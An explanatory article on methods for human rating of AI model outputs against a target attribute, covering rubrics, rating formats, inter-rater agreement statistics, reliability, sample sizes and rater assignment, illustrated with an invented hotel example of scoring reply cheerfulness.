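# Human Rating of AI Outputs Against a Target Attribute or Distribution: Scales, Consistency and Cost

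## What raters are asked to do

In human rating, people score an AI model's outputs to find out whether the outputs have a property that the model's developers want. An output is one text or image that the model produces in response to an instruction, called the prompt. The people who score outputs are called raters, and are also called annotators, labelers or evaluators in some papers. The wanted property, such as a positive tone or adherence to a stated value, is the target attribute. A target that concerns a whole set of outputs, such as equal numbers of women and men across a thousand pictures, is a target distribution.

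People do this work because tone and values are hard to observe directly. Software can count exclamation marks, but that count doesn't measure cheerfulness. AI models can also act as graders, and did so in about half of the 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 that Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read in full for *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. Researchers increasingly use human ratings to check these AI graders, so the human ratings still have to be sound.

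In an invented example, a hotel chain wants a model to answer guests' messages cheerfully. It hires three raters to score replies from two candidates, model A and model B, for cheerfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

### The steps of a rating study

Rating begins with a definition of the attribute. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from the social sciences that separates the broad idea of a concept from the explicit definition a study adopts, and both from the instruments that produce the scores. In their example, text that demeans social groups, they narrow the concept to particular groups and to patterns a reader can spot, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and only then turn to raters and guidelines. The hotel might define a reply as cheerful to the extent that its wording expresses gladness about the guest or the stay.

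The hotel uses the definition to write a rubric, which describes what each score means. Here 1 is gloomy or curt, 3 is friendly, and 5 is openly delighted. Wallach and colleagues want guidelines to contain examples and counterexamples, and a pilot round to reveal ambiguities before the real rating begins. They point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both relied on paid online workers and defined a stereotype only in general terms, so each worker had to decide alone whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

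The next step is to choose the prompts. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024), a standard form for recording the details of a rating study, lists the usual ways to select what raters see: at random, at random within categories so that the sample mirrors the full set, or by hand for variety. The hotel picks three messages by hand: one praising the view, one asking about parking and one complaining about a cold breakfast. Both models receive these messages with the same instruction to reply cheerfully, which yields six replies. Real studies are larger, with a median of 170 rated samples and three raters in the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed.

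Before anyone scores the replies, the hotel removes the models' names and shuffles the order, because a rater who knows that model B is the expensive new one may let that affect the score. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), a test of image models on pictures that must contain long passages of text, hid the models' identities, the automatic scores and the other raters' judgments, and showed the images in random order. Three raters independently scored every image on four dimensions, giving 10,800 scores in all. *RankGen* (2022), a system for improving generated text, kept computer scientists off its panel so that no rater would know the research, and admitted only people who got at least 80% right on a screening test of 20 pairs.

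Shuffling matters because raters tire, get better at the task, and let one reply affect how they judge the next. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) explains that if model A's replies always came first, any of these effects could be mistaken for a difference between the models. Random order is usually enough. Using every possible order is more thorough, but four items already have 24 orders and the hotel's six replies have 720. The same guide recommends a practice round with some very good and some very bad outputs, so that raters settle how they will use the scale before their scores count.

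Then each rater scores each reply alone, and the hotel averages.

| Guest's message | Model | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the view | A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |
| Praise for the view | B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Question about parking | A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 |
| Question about parking | B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 |
| Complaint about breakfast | A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 |
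| Complaint about breakfast | B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| All three messages | A | 3.67 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.56 |
| All three messages | B | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.00 | 3.89 |

Model B scores a third of a point higher than A, entirely because of the complaint. If the hotel had left complaints out of its prompts, A would have won by 4.17 to 3.83, so the result depends on how well the chosen messages match the ones guests really send. Three messages are also far too few to choose a model on.

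Averaging these scores assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. But the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank replies without fixing the distances between them. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, reports the objection that most statistical measures do not suit such data. Researchers still average the scores because the result is easy to read.

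### Response formats

The hotel's simplest alternative was to ask raters whether each reply is cheerful, yes or no. Raters can answer this quickly, but their answers don't distinguish a faintly warm reply from a delighted one.

A scale from 1 to 5, which papers often call a Likert scale, lets raters record some differences of degree. A continuous slider, often running from 0 to 100, allows finer distinctions. *Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) notes that a bare score does not tell the developer which passage caused it.

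In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the more cheerful one. This can reveal differences too small to change a score on a scale. But Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) point out in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that the answers are only relative. One model can win every comparison while both sound glum. One remedy is to ask the rater how much more cheerful the winner is. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of models. Two models need one comparison per message, but ten need 45 if every pair is compared.

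Best-worst scaling requires fewer judgments than comparing every pair of replies. To rate cheerfulness, for example, a rater sees several replies, usually four, and picks the most and least cheerful. With four replies, those two choices determine the order within five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Researchers commonly score a reply by the share of times raters picked it as most cheerful minus the share of times they picked it as least cheerful.

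No single rating format dominates. Mei and colleagues found yes-or-no questions in 26% of the papers they examined, pairwise comparison in 22%, Likert scales in 22% and other numeric scales in 21%, with some papers using more than one. The format is chosen separately from the attribute, so raters could judge cheerfulness, for example, in any of these formats.

### Attribute and quality

Rating how cheerful a reply is differs from rating how good it is. *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020) sorts the properties people rate into three types. For correctness criteria, such as grammaticality, a perfect output is one with no errors. Goodness criteria, such as fluency, have no such maximum, but more is better in nearly every setting. For features, such as being funny, whether more is better depends on the system, since humour improves a story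 generator but makes a program that writes nursing reports worse.

Target attributes are mostly features in this sense, so a high score is not necessarily a good one. In a later and larger version of the scheme, *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) note that for some features neither end of the scale is better, and the better system is the one that hits a required level, as with summaries written for different reading levels. Suppose the hotel decides that 4 is right and that 5 annoys guests. A reply that scores 5 then misses the target by as much as one that scores 3. Averages can also mislead, because a model whose replies alternate between 3 and 5 averages exactly 4 without ever hitting it. For a target in the middle of the scale, the useful figure is each reply's distance from the target.

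A developer normally wants both conformity and quality. The same taxonomy gives an example similar to the hotel's, in which a company is choosing between two systems that summarise accommodation listings. The company wants better language, good coverage of the selling points, fewer mistakes and a length near a given target. One end of the scale is best for each of the first three, but a summary can overshoot the target length.

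Studies usually ask about fluency separately from the target attribute, because one question about overall quality would blend the two into a middling score and hide what went wrong. A model told to be cheerful may write "So happy you love view, you come back soon yes!", which deserves a 5 for cheerfulness and perhaps a 2 for fluency. Meaning also needs its own check. In style transfer, where a model rewrites a text in another style, van der Lee and colleagues want raters to check both that the style has changed and that the meaning has been preserved. A cheerful reply that promises free parking the hotel does not have would fail the check on meaning.

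When raters answer several questions about a text at once, their answers tend to be correlated, according to an experiment that van der Lee and colleagues cite. Showing the text again for each question weakens the correlation. Some researchers conclude from such correlations that raters cannot tell the criteria apart, and ask only for a rating of overall quality. That rating may be enough for ranking general-purpose systems, but it is no use to a hotel that needs to know how cheerful a text is.

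What a rating measures depends more on the wording of the question than on the name of the attribute. Belz and colleagues describe a study that reported scores for "naturalness" but had asked raters whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence. They classify the scores as a measure of similarity to a native speaker, because raters answer the question they are given. If the hotel's form asks "How nice is this reply?", the ratings measure niceness, even if the hotel's report calls it something else.

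### Agreement, reliability and validity

Three words describe how far anyone can trust the scores, and writers often run them together.

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which different raters give the same output the same score. The hotel's raters match exactly on two of the six replies and never differ by more than one point. Researchers usually summarise agreement with a statistic that corrects for matches by chance.

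Reliability is how closely the scores would match if the hotel repeated the rating. Agreement among raters is evidence of reliability, but scores can be reliable even when raters disagree. Rater 2 never scores above the others and scores three replies a point below both. If all three raters score the same way next month, the averages will be the same despite the disagreement. One rater's steadiness across two occasions is called intra-rater consistency. Raters can also agree on scores that are unreliable. If all three had read the replies in the same fixed order, each might have marked down a plain reply because it followed a gushing one. They would have agreed, but a second round in another order would have given different scores.

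Validity is how far the scores reflect the attribute they are meant to measure. Suppose model B's answer to the breakfast complaint, which all three raters scored 4, read: "We thank you for your valued feedback and remain at your service." This is courteous but expresses no gladness, so by the hotel's definition it deserves a 2. The raters agreed perfectly because they all mistook courtesy for gladness. Fresh raters using the same rubric might repeat the mistake, so the score may be reliable without being valid. If each rater had given that answer a 2, model B's average would fall from 3.89 to 3.22 and model A would win.

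Celikyilmaz and colleagues write that high agreement generally means a well-defined task and differences that raters notice consistently. The breakfast reply is compatible with that reading, because the raters had a clear task in mind, although it was the wrong one. Low agreement is not always the raters' fault, since it can also come from a vague rubric or from outputs that hardly differ.

Checking validity therefore takes evidence from outside the table. Wallach and colleagues describe several kinds, one of which closely fits the hotel's problem. They argue that scores for demeaning text should not simply track scores for neighbouring concepts such as hostility or negative sentiment. To test this, a researcher can look at the scores for texts already known to be hostile without demeaning anyone. The hotel could likewise mix in a few replies that are polite but flat. If raters give those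 4s, the rubric needs a counterexample. The hotel could also compare its scores with those from an already validated measure of cheerfulness, or ask people who answer guests for a living what its definition leaves out.

### What the ratings are for

Developers use ratings to test a model or to train one. Test scores help them choose between two models or judge whether a new instruction made the replies more cheerful. In training, a developer can train the model on only the highest-rated replies, or train a second model to predict the raters' judgments and then adjust the first so that its predicted scores rise. A flaw in validity does more harm in training than in a test, where it leads to one wrong choice of model. If the scores reward politeness, training on them teaches the model to be polite instead of cheerful.

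The hotel could instead ask the raters to write cheerful replies themselves and train the model to imitate them. Papers also call these written examples demonstrations. Writing a reply usually takes longer than scoring one, but it can show the model a kind of reply that it never produces on its own. Written examples are an alternative to ratings for training but not for testing, because the hotel still has to find out whether the trained model's new replies are cheerful.

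## How agreement is measured and how many ratings are enough

The hotel's three raters gave identical scores to only two of the six replies. Whether that matters depends on how the hotel will use the scores. If it plans to train a model on individual replies, each reply's score has to be accurate. If it only wants to choose between model A and model B, errors on single replies can average out, and raters who often disagree may still rank the models the same way every time.

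### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same score. Raters 1 and 3 match on five of the hotel's six replies, raters 1 and 2 on three, and raters 2 and 3 on two, so the average agreement is 56%. The figure is easy to understand, but it counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. It also includes matches that happen by chance, since two people who answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins would match half the time.

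Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for luck when two raters sort outputs into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each gave their usual share of yes answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance.

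For the same rate of agreement, the correction for chance makes kappa lower when most replies get the same answer. Suppose two raters judge whether 100 replies are cheerful and agree on 90, both saying yes to 85 and no to 5. On the other ten, each rater says yes to five that the other rejects, so each says yes to 90 in all. Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. If the replies are more mixed, and both raters say yes to 45 and no to 45 with the same split on the other ten, chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80, although the raters still agree on 90 replies.

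Statisticians call this the prevalence problem. Developers run into it when they succeed, because a model that has learned to be cheerful produces few replies that aren't. The low kappa is partly justified, since each rater rejected ten replies in the lopsided batch and the other agreed on only five of them, which is little evidence that the pair can recognise a gloomy reply. The manual for GATE, a software toolkit for processing text, recommends reporting agreement on each category alongside kappa. Agreement on yes is twice the number of joint yes answers divided by the total of both raters' yes answers, or 170/180 = 0.94. Agreement on no is 10/20 = 0.50. In the mixed batch both figures are 0.90.

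*The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) discusses prevalence and a second effect, bias, which arises when one rater favours a category more than the other does. Suppose two raters agree on 60 replies out of 100, both saying yes to 45 and no to 15. If they split the 40 disagreements evenly, kappa is 0.12. If rater 1 says yes in all 40, kappa rises to 0.25, because raters with such different habits would agree less often by chance. A version of kappa that pools both raters' answers before calculating chance agreement gives 0.12 in both cases.

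Krippendorff's alpha also pools the answers, and it handles scores with an order. Klaus Krippendorff's own guide, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), lists its uses: any number of raters, any type of scale, tables with gaps, and small samples. The formula compares disagreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average squared distance between two scores for the same output. Expected disagreement is the average squared distance between any two scores in the whole table. For ordinal scores, the distance between two values is the number of scores in the table that lie between them, plus half the number of scores at each value. The hotel's table has two 2s, three 3s, eleven 4s and two 5s. The distance from 2 to 3 is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and the distance from 3 to 4 is 1.5 + 5.5 = 7. Averaging the squared distances gives an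 observed disagreement of 16.3 and an expected disagreement of 43.7, so alpha is 1 − 16.3/43.7 = 0.63.

The same 18 scores give an alpha of 0.27 if the numbers are treated as unordered labels, and 0.67 if every step on the scale is treated as equal. A paper that reports alpha without naming the version therefore omits important information. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, but those cut-offs are conventions. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that coefficients like alpha, which give small disagreements less weight than large ones, may suit many tasks better than kappa, although their values are even harder to interpret.

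The intraclass correlation divides the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) into parts due to real differences between outputs, differences in leniency between raters, and leftover noise. For the hotel, these are 0.556, 0.100 and 0.122. The correlation for one rater is the outputs' share of the total, 0.556 / 0.778 = 0.71. Averaging three raters cuts the leniency and noise parts to a third, which raises the correlation to 0.88. A third version ignores leniency, on the reasoning that a uniformly strict rater doesn't change the ranking, and gives 0.82 for one rater. The hotel could truthfully report any of these figures, so readers need to know which one it used.

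Split-half reliability directly measures how consistent average scores are. Researchers randomly divide the ratings into two halves, correlate the average scores from each half, and repeat with many random divisions. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, did this with news summaries from four systems and from human writers. Sixty crowdworkers scored the summaries for coherence on a scale from 1 to 7, with three ratings per summary. Agreement on individual summaries was low, with an ordinal alpha of 0.22. But when Steen and Markert split the ratings into halves that shared no raters or documents, the average scores of the five sources correlated at 0.96, because averaging had largely canceled out the disagreements over single summaries. The sources' averages ranged widely, from 3.52 to 5.25, and a correlation that high would be harder to get with five models of nearly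 equal quality.

| Measure | Data it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any categories | Ignores luck and near misses |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories | Drops when one category dominates |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal version | Any number of raters, ranked scores, incomplete tables | Value is hard to interpret |
| Intraclass correlation | Numeric scores with roughly equal steps | Several versions with different values |
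| Split-half reliability | Averages over many raters | Stays high when all raters make the same mistake |

### Averaging over several raters

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much steadier an average becomes as raters are added. If r is the reliability of a single rating, meaning the expected correlation between two raters' scores for the same outputs, then

reliability of the mean of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

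With r at 0.40, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67, and the average of ten has a reliability of 4 / 4.6 = 0.87. Going from one rater to three adds 0.27, while going from three to ten adds only 0.20.

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of creativity in drawings by language models, used the formula to plan its ratings. In an existing collection of 11,075 drawings, single creativity ratings correlated at 0.39. The drawings had a median of eight ratings each, which gave the averaged ratings a reliability of 0.84. The researchers aimed for a reliability of at least 0.75, which takes 3 × (1 − r) / r raters, rounded up, where r is the correlation between single ratings. If r were 0.40, they would need five raters. They estimated r for their own task in a pilot with 30 drawings and used bounds on those estimates to calculate that they needed 12 ratings per drawing for creativity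 and 8 for recognisability. They collected 12 for both.

The formula assumes that raters' errors are unrelated, and averaging does not remove a mistake they all share. Reliability also depends on how varied the outputs are. For example, r is 0.40 if the variance between outputs is 0.40 and the variance from leniency and noise is 0.60. If the next model's outputs have half the variance, r falls to 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, though the raters are no worse.

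### The error in a model's average score

The Spearman-Brown formula applies to the scores of individual outputs. A hotel choosing between models cares about each model's average score, and the best way to spend money on ratings is different for that purpose.

Each score is the model's true average plus three departures from it: how far this reply differs from the model's usual reply, how lenient this rater is, and noise, which covers moods, slips and one-off reactions. Let O, L and E be the variances of those departures. The hotel collects n replies from a model, buys k ratings for each, and divides the work equally among R raters. The average then contains n different replies, R different levels of leniency and n × k separate bits of noise. When independent quantities are averaged, the variance is that of a single one divided by how many there are, so

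variance of the model's average = O/n + L/R + E/(n × k)

The square root is the standard error, roughly how far the average would typically move if the hotel repeated the study with new replies and new raters.

Suppose O is 0.40, L is 0.10 and E is 0.50, so the reliability of a single rating is 0.40. Leniency and noise together then have a variance of 0.60, which is realistic. In *SHOE* (2026), five people rated how similar pairs of human-object interactions were on a scale from 0 to 4. Their scores for the same pair had a standard deviation of about 0.76, so leniency and noise together had a variance of 0.58. Averaging the five ratings reduced the standard error for each pair to 0.34.

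Now the hotel buys 600 ratings of one model. It can rate 600 replies once each or 200 replies three times each. The noise term is 0.50/600 either way, but rating each reply three times triples the first term, from 0.40/600 to 0.40/200, with no offsetting gain. The standard errors are as follows.

| Raters in the pool | 600 replies, one rating each | 200 replies, three ratings each |
|---|---|---|
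| 600 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 30 | 0.070 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.187 | 0.190 |

Rating more replies is clearly better when the pool of raters is large, but the advantage almost disappears with three raters, because L/R is then 0.033, much larger than the other terms. The three raters may be lenient as a group, and rating more replies won't reveal that.

Rating each reply once has other drawbacks. The hotel can't measure agreement unless some replies are rated more than once, though it could send 60 replies to a second rater and have another 480 rated only once. Single ratings are also a poor basis for choosing individual replies to train on. The comparison also assumes that new replies cost nothing and that the hotel has enough different guest messages.

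The leniency term does vanish when the hotel compares two models and every rater scores both equally often. A rater who adds half a point to everything raises both models' averages by the same amount, so subtracting one average from the other removes the effect. If the hotel buys 600 single ratings for each model, the standard error of the difference is 0.055 when the same three raters score both models, but 0.264, nearly five times as large, when each model has its own three raters. Using the same guest messages for both models helps in a similar way, since a message that is hard to answer cheerfully lowers both models' scores.

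One rater may like model A's exclamation marks while another finds them grating, and with only three raters, such preferences can look like a real difference between models. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which all systems were equally good but raters differed in harshness and in which system they favoured. They based the size of these differences on their own data. Each study had 100 documents and three ratings per summary. An ordinary significance test should have found a false difference in 5% of the studies, but it found one in about 40% when the same three raters scored every summary. The error rate rose because the test treats every score as independent, even when the same person gave many of them. Steen and Markert recommend either a mixed-effects model, which estimates each rater's habits along with the differences between systems, or averaging the scores within separate groups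 of raters before testing.

With a large pool, the hotel needs about 2 × (O + E) × (2.8/d)² replies from each model, each with one rating, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% level. For the third of a point that separated A and B, that is about 127 replies per model. Halving the difference quadruples the number of replies, so a difference of 0.2 takes about 350 per model and a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,400.

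Published studies are often smaller than this. If three people each scored 170 replies from both models, in line with the medians Mei and colleagues found, the standard error of the difference would be 0.082, and a difference would have to exceed 0.16 to be significant. Adding a modest variance of 0.02 for each rater's taste in each model raises that threshold to 0.28.

### Whether averaging the scores is legitimate

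All this arithmetic assumes that the steps on a scale are equal, which may not be true of ordinal scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a review in which 31 of 38 papers with rating scales made this assumption and only one justified it. They also prove that averaging can put two systems in the wrong order even if a rater does see the steps as equal.

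Ethayarajh and Jurafsky model a rater who has an exact private opinion of each text, between 0 and 5, and reports it by rounding up. Suppose the rater privately values both of system A's replies at 3.9, and system B's replies at 3.1 and 4.1. A is better, with an average of 3.9 to B's 3.6. But the rater enters 4 and 4 for A, and 4 and 5 for B, so B wins by 4.5 to 4.0. Rounding added 0.1 to A's average and 0.9 to B's. The ranking flips whenever the worse system's extra gain from rounding exceeds the better system's true lead. Rounding up always adds less than one point, so a flip can only happen when the true gap is smaller than one point. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that the gap is usually this small, because new systems tend to be small improvements on old ones.

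The toy case assumes that opinions of each reply don't vary. If they vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, because raters waver and differ from one another, then a 3.9 sometimes becomes a 5 on the form and a 3.1 sometimes becomes a 3. The expected averages are then 4.34 for A and 4.05 for B, which restores the right order and brings the gap close to the true 0.3. The raters in *SHOE* varied about that much. So disagreement, though otherwise a nuisance, reduces the distortion that rounding causes in averages. The risk of distortion is greatest when raters are very consistent, or when many outputs are bunched at the top of the scale and can't score any higher.

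Steen and Markert's data also give some support for averaging scores. They had raters score summaries for coherence in one study and rank them from best to worst in another. Ranking does not depend on how the points of a scale are spaced. Both studies put the five sources of summaries in the same order, except for two whose average scores did not differ significantly.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested their argument on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. They expected raters to prefer each model to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to those of the smallest model, and to see no difference between human stories and those of the largest. Ninety crowdworkers scored stories from 1 to 5 and also estimated, from what they had read, the percentage chance that one system was a better writer than another. The percentage estimates matched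 all five expectations, while the average scores matched only two.

This evidence against averaging is weaker than it looks. In two of the three failures, the larger model scored higher, by 0.32 and 0.24 points, but the differences were not significant. In the third, raters scored the largest model 0.39 above the human writers, which was significant only at the 10% level, and the belief that the two should tie came from an earlier study. The percentage question also differs from the scale in more than one way, since raters judge a whole system at once instead of one story at a time. For a target attribute such as cheerfulness, it can show that raters think B is more cheerful than A but not by how much, a drawback that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge in general terms.

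Their other objections apply even without rounding. Raters who use the whole scale influence the average more than those who stay within a narrow band. Having the same raters score both models corrects for raters who consistently score high or low, but not for differences in how much of the scale they use. An average can also hide a reply bad enough to make a model unusable, such as one that insults a guest. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale, with examples of the best and worst possible outputs so that all raters share the same endpoints. They think this works for translation, where a correct answer exists, but not for stories, where the best outputs are too varied. Cheerful replies to hotel guests probably fall in between. The hotel could show all raters the same gloomy reply and the same delighted one, though a delighted reply can take many forms.

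### Studies of how to divide the work

Formulas rest on simplifying assumptions, so several groups have tested study designs by drawing many small simulated studies from large sets of real ratings. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used machine translations of 181 documents, from 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and a weighting scheme converted them into scores. Three translators rated every translation, which made it possible to simulate smaller studies with different assignments of raters.

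Riley and colleagues' measure, stable ranking probability, is the share of pairs of simulated studies in which every significant difference in the first study points the same way in the second. They chose this strict test because most pairs of systems in their data were easy to tell apart, and ordinary correlations would have reflected mainly those easy cases.

Stability improved most when one rater scored all the systems' translations of a given document. In the English-German data, this roughly doubled stability compared with unrestricted assignment. Giving each rater equally many translations from every system, but from different documents, also helped a lot, though generally less. The variance formula suggests this is because equal shares remove the effect of a rater's leniency from the comparison, while using the same document also removes the effects of the text's difficulty and any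 strictness the rater has about that kind of text.

Riley and colleagues also confirmed that studies with one rating on each of n documents were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

Giving raters equal workloads produced more stable rankings for German, while very unequal workloads did so for Chinese. The Chinese raters agreed more about the overall ranking of systems but less about individual documents, so the ranking stayed much the same whichever rater did most of the work. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, together with clear guidelines and training to reduce the disagreement on individual documents.

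They also tried z-scores, which replace each score with its distance from that rater's own average, divided by the rater's own standard deviation. This removes differences in how lenient raters are and how widely they use the scale. It helped only modestly in well-designed studies and much more in studies that had assigned raters carelessly. A hotel that has already collected scores from carelessly assigned raters can still partly correct them this way.

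All of these raters were professionals, so crowdworkers may need a different arrangement. Riley and colleagues also point out that a stable ranking can still be wrong. Their advice covers how to rank systems, not how to score individual segments. They cite earlier work on crowd ratings, which found that a single translated segment needed at least 15 ratings for a trustworthy score.

Steen and Markert reached the same conclusion about single ratings with crowdworkers. They sampled small studies from their summary ratings, with either one or several raters per summary. At equal cost, the single-rating studies matched the full results at least as well, and usually better. In simulations, single-rating studies were also always more likely to detect a real difference. The chance of detecting a difference dropped sharply when only a few people did the rating, even with the design fixed at 100 documents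 and three ratings per summary. A paper that reports "100 summaries, three ratings each" could have used three raters or 300, and its chance of detecting a difference would be very different in each case.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large comparison of computer voices in Indian languages, measured how many raters were needed for a subset's ranking of the systems to correlate with the final ranking at 0.95 or more. It took around 100 raters with seven systems and around 200 with five. The threshold may explain why fewer systems needed more raters. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.90 with five systems, which fails, but only to 0.96 with seven, which passes. The order settled before the scores did, so small gaps between neighbouring systems remained uncertain.

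*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the advice to rate each output once. The researchers ran simulations to find how many items and how many ratings per item a study needs to tell a near-perfect model from a slightly worse one. The models imitate human raters, for instance by scoring comments for toxicity, and the better model is the one whose scores are closer to the human scores. When the researchers measured closeness by the average gap between model and human scores, more ratings per item helped most, and the comparison needed at least 25 raters per item even with 1,000 items. When they counted the items on which each model was closer, more items helped most, because small errors in the average human score seldom change which model is closer.

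*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to categories such as toxic and not toxic, with a fixed total number of ratings. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten ratings per item. But the best split between the number of items and the ratings per item depended on the measure. For the comments in a large toxicity dataset, testing whether a model matched the majority answer took 2,500 ratings and worked best with one per item, while testing whether it matched the full spread of answers took only 1,000, with 120 per item. Pandita and colleagues did not collect new ratings to check the predictions because doing so was beyond their budget.

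In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a plain-language account of that work, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that practitioners often need more than ten. This is sound advice for a developer who wants to know whether a model reproduces the range of human opinion, but it doesn't carry over to a hotel that wants to know which model is more cheerful on average. For that case, Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their method by dropping the human reference answers and simulating only the ratings that each model's outputs receive.

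Their finding about gaps does matter to a hotel that aims for the middle of the scale and so measures each reply's distance from the target. A distance can't be negative, so noise raises the average distance instead of canceling out. Suppose the target is 4, a reply's true rating is also 4, and single ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.76, as in *SHOE*. The reply's measured distance from the target will average 0.61 with one rating, 0.35 with three and 0.19 with ten. Rating more replies won't shrink that error. The hotel needs either to collect several ratings per reply or to average the squared distances and subtract the part due to noise, which it can estimate by having a batch of replies rated twice.

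The earlier simulations also treated every rating as coming from a new person. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) instead tracked who gave each rating. In the toxicity dataset, where the same people rated comments in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures and doubled on three others. Researchers can make this correction only if the data records who gave each rating, and public datasets often omit this.

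## Experiments that compare rating formats

Raters use scales differently. Comparisons avoid this problem because the rater only picks, for example, the more cheerful of two replies. Several groups have collected both scale ratings and comparisons for the same items to test whether comparisons give more consistent results, and how much they cost.

### Rating scales and best-worst scaling

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) used two formats to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English terms are. About half the terms were single words, and the rest were short phrases that combined such words with a negator ("not"), a modal verb ("might") or an adverb of degree ("very"). For the rating scale, crowdworkers rated each term 20 times on nine points from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, the researchers arranged the terms at random into 6,414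 sets of four, with every term in eight sets, and ten workers picked the most positive and the most negative term in each set. Each format therefore took 64,140 annotations, counting each rating, or each pair of picks, as one annotation.

Each term's score is its share of best picks minus its share of worst picks. In an invented example, ten workers see this set:

| Term | Picked as most positive | Picked as most negative | Score |
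|---|---|---|---|
| delighted | 9 | 0 | +0.9 |
| fine | 1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| nothing wrong | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| gloomy | 0 | 9 | −0.9 |

In the experiment, each term's final score combined the picks from all eight sets it appeared in. The scores within a set add up to zero because each worker picks one best term and one worst term.

Best-worst scaling had a split-half reliability of 0.98, against 0.95 for the rating scale. It reached 0.95 with about 9,600 annotations in each half, or three per term, while the rating scale needed about 32,000, or ten per term. The gap was widest for awkward phrases. For 83 positive phrases containing a negator, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with the rating scale.

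Kiritchenko and Mohammad also had workers rate 180 terms twice, at intervals from a few minutes to a few days. The workers changed 37% of their scores. These changes averaged 1.27 points and were more common after longer intervals. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* says the experiment showed that individuals are more consistent over time with best-worst scaling, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad report this retest only for the rating scale. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) found that people's best-worst choices were more repeatable than their full rankings, even within minutes. They studied preferences, and their result doesn't show how best-worst scaling compares with ratings.

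Best-worst scaling needs fewer annotations but may not save time. Each annotation involves reading four terms and making two choices. By the time best-worst scaling matched the rating scale, its workers had read 12 terms for every term on the list, compared with ten for the scale's workers. Reading time hardly matters for single words, but a hotel reply takes much longer to read than to score, so most of the saving could disappear.

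The split-half figures also overstate the consistency of best-worst scaling. Kiritchenko and Mohammad split the annotations of each set into two halves, so both halves covered the same 6,414 sets. A term that happened to be grouped with low-scoring terms scored well in both halves, which raised the correlation between them.

A simple calculation suggests that the effect is large. Suppose workers never make mistakes, and a term is more positive than 60% of the list. When it is grouped with three random terms, it is the most positive with probability 0.6³ = 0.22 and the least positive with probability 0.4³ = 0.06, so its expected score is about 0.15. With only eight sets, its score varies around that value with a standard deviation of 0.18, depending on which terms it is grouped with. Over the whole list, scores from two fresh draws of eight sets per term would correlate at only about 0.90,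 whereas reusing the same sets would give a correlation of 1.

Luck of this kind may explain why the best-worst scores of positive phrases with a negator had a correlation of only −0.05 with their rating-scale scores, even though the best-worst scores looked fairly stable. These phrases probably lie close together, just above neutral, so the other phrases in a set can affect a phrase's score more than its meaning does. Developers who use best-worst scaling should therefore prefer many different sets to many judgments of the same sets. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found the two options equally reliable, but their test reused the sets, so it couldn't detect the benefit of having more of them.

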